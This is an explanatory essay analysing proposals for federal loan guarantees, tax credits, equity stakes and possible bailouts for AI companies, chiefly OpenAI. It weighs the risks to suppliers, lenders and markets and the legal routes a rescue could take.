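This argument about where chips are made could justify guaranteeing loans for American-made chips, but Friar didn't mention limiting the guarantee to them. Her own argument, that lenders don't know how long chips will last, is a weaker reason for public support. The government doesn't know either, and lenders ordinarily lend less or charge more when they are uncertain about an asset. Public support would make more sense if lenders were exaggerating the risk, or if the country stood to gain much more from the chips than their owners could earn.

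One TBPN host defended federal lending by pointing to Tesla, which repaid its government loan with interest. That loan was a success, but as with the 2008 bailouts, repayment doesn't show that the government was paid enough for the risk. The other host argued that lenders who can't lose money will lend as much as they can, a problem known as moral hazard. Another point raised on the show was that a railroad bubble at least leaves behind track that trains can use for decades, whereas chips soon wear out or become obsolete.

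Other critics objected to who would benefit. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the idea a worse form of regulatory capture (an industry bending the government to its own interests) than any US legislation he knew of. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argued in *If you thought the 2008 bank bailout* that workers already facing layoffs shouldn't have to pay for companies that spend far more than they earn. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

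Sacks's point about competitors is a good argument against propping up one company, but a weaker one against a program open to every AI company, which wouldn't need to pick a winner. However, such a program would leave taxpayers guaranteeing many loans secured by the same kind of asset. A much better new chip could make all the old ones lose value at once, and the defaults would come together. The case for public support is stronger for chip factories, where supply is clearly a problem, than for chips that AI companies are already eager to buy.

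### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

Within days of Altman's denial, reporters turned to a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on October 27. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35 percent tax credit that Congress created for chip factories, to also cover grid equipment, AI server production, and "AI data centers." He separately asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", but for manufacturers of products such as copper, aluminum, electrical steel, and grid parts such as transformers, which can take more than two years to arrive.

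In the letter, OpenAI therefore doesn't ask for guarantees on data center loans, and the letter doesn't contradict what Altman literally said. PYMNTS reported his defense that help for a domestic supply chain is "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". That is true of the aid to manufacturers, but it is a weak defense of the tax credit, which would put public money directly into data centers. Much of that money might go first to partners such as Oracle and Microsoft, which run the data centers OpenAI uses, but OpenAI could expect to benefit through lower prices. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) concluded that the company was still seeking federal support, "just not for itself directly."

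The September paper is much harder to reconcile with Altman's statement two months later that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers. It calls for more federal guarantees of loans to AI companies so that they can buy American-made chips in large numbers, and lists lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. Altman could reply that the purpose was to support American factories, or that OpenAI had published the idea without discussing it with officials, but the company had still endorsed guarantees for the most expensive equipment in its data centers. Friar's answer was close to company policy, but left out the condition that the chips be made in America.

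Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the matter with both the White House and OpenAI. On November 18 she wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had received the October letter. She asked whether officials had met AI companies about a backstop or prepared an "explicit or implicit" one (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She overstated one point, writing that OpenAI wanted guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government fund strategic industries, and that these could prop up its data centers. Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers and stocks of raw materials. The White House never replied, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), published by her office.

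Warren made a stronger argument in her January 28 letter to Altman. She observed that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI specifically but not for the industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit greatly from industry-wide guarantees (Warren, 2026). She also quoted a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI had asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure. She asked what OpenAI had discussed with officials, how much a guarantee would save it in debt costs, and whether it would share any gains with taxpayers. She set a deadline of February 13 for answers, and no public reply from OpenAI is known.

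### The insurer of last resort

A remark by Altman also made people suspicious. On the day of Friar's interview, the economist Tyler Cowen released a podcast, recorded on October 17, in which Altman said that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" for AI. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen said that the government insures nuclear plants because people are nervous about them even if they are safe, and he wondered whether AI companies would need the same. He was asking who would pay for the harm from an accident, and neither of them mentioned loans for chips.

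Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the government is the insurer of last resort "whether or not they are on paper", as it had been in financial crises and when insurance companies got into trouble. He added that he probably meant this differently from Cowen and didn't want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. In his November 6 post, he said they had been discussing catastrophes, such as someone using AI for a huge cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not the cost of building too many data centers.

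That explanation fits Cowen's question better than Altman's answer. Altman based his prediction on the size of AI's effect on the economy, and his examples suggest AIG more than a cyberattack. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* (2025) took him to mean that letting a very large company fail could do more damage than propping it up. Still, he was predicting what governments do in a disaster, not asking for money. Catastrophe insurance compensates people harmed by AI, while a debt guarantee pays lenders when a company can't repay them, which could easily happen even if AI harms nobody.

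### Other ways for the government to pay

A guarantee is one of several ways to back AI infrastructure with public money. Taxpayers bear the cost of each, but when they pay and what they get in return vary.

| Form of support | When taxpayers pay | What they can lose | Who gains if the company does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Only after a default | The unpaid part of the loan | Owners; the government keeps any fee |
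| Direct loan | At the start | The unpaid part of the loan | Owners; the government earns interest |
| Tax credit | When the company claims it | The whole credit | Owners |
| Purchase commitment | As the company supplies computing power | The cost of computing power they don't need | Owners; the government gets the computing power |
| Equity stake | At the start, or never if the company donates the shares | The price of the shares | Owners and the government, in proportion |

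In the chip example, a direct loan of $9 billion would expose taxpayers to the same $6 billion loss as the guarantee, but the government would have to provide the $9 billion upfront, which makes a loan politically harder to approve. If all $10 billion of chips qualified, the 35 percent tax credit that OpenAI continued to defend would cost $3.5 billion whether the company succeeded or failed. That is less than the guarantee's largest possible loss, but nearly six times its average cost at a 10 percent chance of default.

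OpenAI has also continued to promote purchase commitments. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) proposed that the government sign long-term contracts for computing power, much as data centers sign electricity contracts that can run for decades. This would send a "strong market signal" to investors. A company can borrow against a firm federal contract, so the contract partly serves the purpose of a loan guarantee, but the government gets computing power for its money.

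In a May 2026 letter, Lehane (2026) urged the leaders of Congress to secure a dedicated supply of chips, data centers and energy for national security, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Unlike oil, chips do not keep for decades in storage. Lehane writes that the government needs computing power it can refresh, so taxpayers would be committing to a recurring expense.

An equity stake is the only form in the table that gives taxpayers a direct share of the profits. In early June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His stated aim was to let the public share in the industry's success, and an article by Hale (2026) used the quote "it would make 'em rich" as its headline. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May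 Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not get involved.

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and had proposed that other US AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The government had just delayed the wide release of one OpenAI model and temporarily restricted Anthropic's best models, so both companies had reason to want good relations with Washington before going public. No deal had been announced by then, and it is unclear what became of the offer.

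The government's stake in AIG came with an enormous loan, but OpenAI would get no money for a donated stake, and the government would promise nothing to OpenAI's lenders. If OpenAI later ran short of cash, though, officials would be deciding whether to rescue a company that the public partly owned. Lenders might reasonably conclude that a rescue had become more likely and offer OpenAI cheaper credit, even without a guarantee.

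## Whether the failure of an AI firm would force a rescue

Lenders could reasonably expect a rescue of OpenAI if its failure would do more damage than officials could tolerate. The company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November article *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so it was spending about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. By the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. A company in that position depends on new money from investors and would soon struggle to pay its bills if they stopped supplying it.

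### Suppliers and circular deals

A default by OpenAI would hurt its suppliers first. In June 2026, Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI was committed to more than $1 trillion of deals (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). These included $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power. Those four deals equal about 12 years of OpenAI's current revenue.

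Most of OpenAI's commitments are promises to buy computing power over many years, not debt it already owes. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose a customer but keep its chips and buildings. The danger is that Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI and would still owe that money.

Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products, would add to the losses. For example, a chipmaker might invest $3 billion in a customer and guarantee a $5 billion bank loan to it, and the customer might spend all $8 billion on the chipmaker's chips. If the customer fails and the chips are resold for $2 billion, which goes towards the loan, the chipmaker loses its investment and owes the bank the remaining $3 billion. It loses $6 billion in total, against $8 billion in sales, and it also loses the customer's future orders.

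By the end of July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI, and pledged $170 billion of its credit to help AI firms borrow, according to Nolan's *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (2026). It has also discussed financing about $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* (2026). Google backs Anthropic's lease payments at five data center sites, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched* (2026).

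When a customer fails, these guarantees shift losses from the bank to the supplier, and Nvidia and Google can afford large ones. The banks would be in trouble only if so many customers failed together that the suppliers couldn't cover all the losses.

### The lenders behind the data centers

*AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* (Place, 2026) warned that banks' losses on AI loans could spread to the rest of the economy. The Federal Reserve's November stability report put the largest US banks' exposure to companies and projects involved in the AI buildout at close to $1 trillion, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026). That figure includes lending to giant technology companies and electric utilities, most of which would survive OpenAI's failure. The Fed still called the banking system sound.

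Much of the riskier debt is outside the banks. A special-purpose vehicle borrows to build a data center and rents it to a technology company, which often keeps the debt off its own balance sheet. Some of the money comes from private credit (loans from investment funds), and life insurers also hold some of the riskier debt.

If an insurer failed because of such losses, state guaranty associations would protect its policyholders up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. The associations bill surviving insurers for the cost, and many states let those insurers deduct part of the bill from their taxes. Taxpayers would therefore bear some of the loss without a vote on a bailout. The associations can collect only a limited amount each year, so if several large insurers failed at once, Congress would face pressure to help retirees even if it opposed rescuing OpenAI.

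Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the losses probably wouldn't spread as they did in 2008. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), he points out that some firms that held risky mortgage assets had leverage of 30 to 40 times or more and relied on overnight loans. A firm with $30 of assets for each dollar of its own money loses all of that money if its assets fall 3.3 percent. The listed funds that make many private credit loans have borrowed about one dollar for each dollar of their own, so their assets would have to fall by about half before the funds' lenders lost anything. The funds' debts also come due closer to when the loans they made are repaid.

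Furman is also reassured that lenders are so worried. Insurance against a default by CoreWeave costs about 12 percent of the debt per year. If lenders expect to recover 40 percent after a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, or somewhat less after allowing for the insurer's profit. Insuring Oracle's debt costs about 3 percent, four times as much as a year earlier. At least for CoreWeave, lenders evidently don't think a government rescue is likely.

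But a borrower that needs new money every quarter can fail if its lenders get nervous. Some banks have become reluctant to finance AI deals even with guarantees from companies such as Google, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Furman also says the risks are growing. The five biggest AI spenders invested about half the cash their businesses generated in 2024, and 95 percent over the last four quarters.

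### Share prices and the Nvidia scare

A default at OpenAI would probably hit the whole stock market, and a fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026 partly tested how officials might respond. AI shares were already falling when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal on November 12. By November 20, Nvidia had lost a third of its value in less than two weeks, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies was more than 10 percent below its recent high. President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board over the weekend, and on Monday it reinstated Huang. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent that day. Asked whether the falling market had influenced him, Trump said "probably so", according to *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026).

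The relief didn't last. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *"黄仁勋效应"救得了股价救不了债市* (2026) that CoreWeave's shares fell 13 percent on Tuesday and the yield on one of its bonds passed 17 percent. On Wednesday morning Nvidia's shares lost much of what they had regained, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026).

Lenders lost money on paper. CoreWeave's bond pays 9.75 percent and matures in 2031, so a 17 percent yield implies a price of about 77 cents on the dollar. Bondholders who hold it to maturity will still be repaid in full unless CoreWeave defaults. Borrowing had already become harder, and in October another neocloud, Nebius, dropped plans for a bond sale.

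Nvidia was profitable throughout, so the episode offers little evidence of how a default would spread. It does suggest that a falling market can prompt this president to intervene in a company's affairs within days, though he used political pressure rather than public money.

A fall in AI investment could do more lasting damage than a fall in share prices. Myers West testified that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US economic output. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?* quotes a November 2025 article which argued that AI was probably keeping the economy out of recession, whereas few people had worried about what would happen if Pets.com failed in the dot-com crash.

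That is a better reason to worry about a slump than to rescue a company. Many of the chips are imported, so a cut in spending would reduce US output by less than the amount cut. Furman expects lower share prices to have a modest effect on consumer spending, because households didn't spend much more when prices rose. The government can respond to a recession with lower interest rates and aid to households. In mid-November traders were nearly certain that the Fed would raise rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026), so the Fed had room to change course.

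### Users who couldn't quickly switch

Businesses and government agencies that rely on OpenAI's models would need time to test a replacement on their own tasks and adapt their software to it. Rivals might not have enough spare computing power to serve them all at once.

David Sacks replied that other companies would take a failed firm's place. This is convincing if OpenAI fails because of its own bad decisions, since rivals could hire its staff and rent its data centers, but less so if customers won't pay enough for AI to cover its cost, because the rivals would then be in trouble too. A few weeks after Friar's remark, Leicht doubted in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, given the company's many deals and its effect on investors' confidence.

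An AI firm that filed for bankruptcy could keep serving its users for a time. Under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, a company keeps operating while it reorganizes its debts, and creditors generally can't seize its assets. To save money, OpenAI could stop training new models and continue to serve existing ones. It could also cancel contracts it couldn't afford, which would protect users but leave suppliers such as Oracle to claim damages alongside other creditors.

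A company losing this much would still need a loan to get through bankruptcy. Private lenders might provide one, since a court can let them be repaid before the old creditors. If they refused, the government could fund the bankruptcy, as it did for General Motors. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. Both approaches would keep the service running without repaying everyone who had financed the company.

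### The contest with China

The argument about China is that the United States must not lose a leading AI developer to a temporary shortage of cash. Leicht partly agrees. He thinks the country has a clear interest in keeping its firms at the frontier, and that some public support can serve that interest. The government set a precedent in 1971 when it rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed, which it considered critical to military production.

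But he thinks a crash would weaken OpenAI's case for a bailout. If AI companies missed their revenue targets badly enough to need one, voters would question whether the technology was as important as the companies had claimed. OpenAI also lacks the political weight of the carmakers, which employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections. OpenAI has relatively few employees, mostly in California. Other companies could also use much of what it owns, because chips and data centers are easier to reuse than a car factory.

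The government could block a sale to a Chinese buyer without spending much. If it wanted to keep OpenAI's models and engineers available to the country, it could finance an American buyer or sign a defense contract without having to repay OpenAI's lenders.

### How OpenAI differs from AIG

Altman's remark about an insurer of last resort invited a comparison with AIG, but the two companies would fail in very different ways.

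| | AIG in September 2008 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debts that can be called at once | Borrowers of its bonds asked for about $24 billion back in under three weeks | Its largest known commitments are purchases spread over years |
| Collateral calls | $32 billion posted on swaps by the end of the month, rising with each downgrade | No known equivalent |
| Substitutes | Banks couldn't quickly replace its protection on their CDOs | Several companies offer competing models |
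| Ability to repay | Valuable insurance companies to pledge | Large losses, and assets that could lose value quickly |

AIG collapsed so fast that officials had only hours to decide whether to rescue it. Bankruptcy would have done little to slow the collapse, because the law lets holders of swaps end their contracts and keep their collateral while other creditors must wait. OpenAI's suppliers would have to wait, so a judge could slow its failure.

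OpenAI compares unfavorably with AIG in the last row of the table. The Federal Reserve could argue that AIG was solvent but short of cash. A loan to OpenAI, which spends twice what it earns, would be more like an investment in its shares, and taxpayers would be less likely to get the money back. The government could tolerate OpenAI's failure more easily than AIG's, and would find it harder to justify a rescue as a loan.

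### Who could legally pay

The president has no ready fund for rescuing a failing AI company. Under the 2010 limits, the Federal Reserve can lend to ordinary companies only through a broad program, and it cannot lend to insolvent ones. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds through such a program, with money from Congress to absorb the first losses. It could try something similar for AI debt, but a company in OpenAI's financial condition would have trouble qualifying.

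The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, allows loans and loan guarantees for industries needed for national defense. To use it mainly to prevent a bankruptcy, the president must certify to Congress that the failure would seriously harm defense production. OpenAI would need more than $40 billion a year to cover losses at its recent rate, far more than Congress has usually provided under the act. Agencies could use their existing budgets to buy more computing power, and the Energy Department can lend to power plants, but neither would cover losses on that scale.

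Anything like the 2008 rescue of the carmakers would need a new law. The authority to start new TARP spending expired in 2010, and the Orderly Liquidation Authority covers only financial companies. Congress passed special laws to guarantee loans to Lockheed in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979, and it could do the same for an AI firm.

Helping OpenAI's lenders would be much easier than rescuing the company itself. Banks can already borrow from the Federal Reserve, and regulators can protect uninsured depositors, as they did in 2023. A broad program could also support the price of data center bonds. The government might therefore let OpenAI go bankrupt and still rescue some of the institutions that financed the buildout. OpenAI's owners would take losses, but the rescue would encourage lenders to fund the next AI boom more freely.

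### Promises of no bailout

On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against rescuing AI companies, or financial institutions that become insolvent because of AI investments. It calls for failing AI firms to go through bankruptcy, for help to go to workers, households and retirement savers, and for more disclosure of the industry's debts. The resolution is nonbinding and leaves existing aid and bankruptcy laws unchanged, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. Senator Adam Schiff published *No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail* on his Substack that month.

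Neither the resolution nor the article would bind anyone in a crisis. Even if a law banned bailouts, the Congress that would have to fund one could repeal it. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a bill to create TARP. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version. A public promise does make a bailout more embarrassing, and Leicht thought the White House's refusal in 2025 had made one less likely. The promise not to help AI companies is fairly believable because officials have alternatives, but the promise not to help banks is much less so, for the reasons that made earlier promises hard to keep. The call for disclosure may be more useful than either promise, since lenders and regulators could act on the information before a crisis.

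The AI Now Institute says the bailout has already started. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as financial or other support that a government gives to a company or industry "to prevent its collapse". It applies the term to federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers, faster government adoption of AI, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. In her testimony, Myers West more cautiously called a bailout "arguably already underway".

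These measures don't meet the institute's own definition, because the institute doesn't show that any of the companies would have collapsed without them, and Microsoft certainly wouldn't have. They are better described as subsidies. The institute has a point about where subsidies can lead, since each one encourages companies to build more and gives the government a larger stake in the result.

### Too big to regulate?

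Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim is a bailout. He thinks the company gains more from seeming too big to fail, which reassures investors and makes politicians afraid to withdraw their support. An official who believes a setback for OpenAI could crash the market will be reluctant to oppose it on permits, copyright or anything else it says it needs. By the same logic, the government might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model or stop a company from building one.

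The Nvidia episode somewhat supports this. Huang's conduct had raised national security questions, but the board said it had received input from senior officials and was confident his return posed no risk. Senator Warren called the decision "reckless" and promised an investigation.

Still, the government can regulate a company that is too big to fail. Congress imposed stricter rules on the largest banks after 2008 because it had been forced to rescue them. The Trump administration temporarily restricted Anthropic's best models in 2026, even though it wanted the industry to grow. Leicht also points out that AI is unpopular, so a politician may gain by opposing it. A company can usually survive having to run a safety test or delay one model. A long halt to data center construction would be a harder choice for the government, because it could push borrowers such as CoreWeave into default and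 lead their lenders to ask for help.
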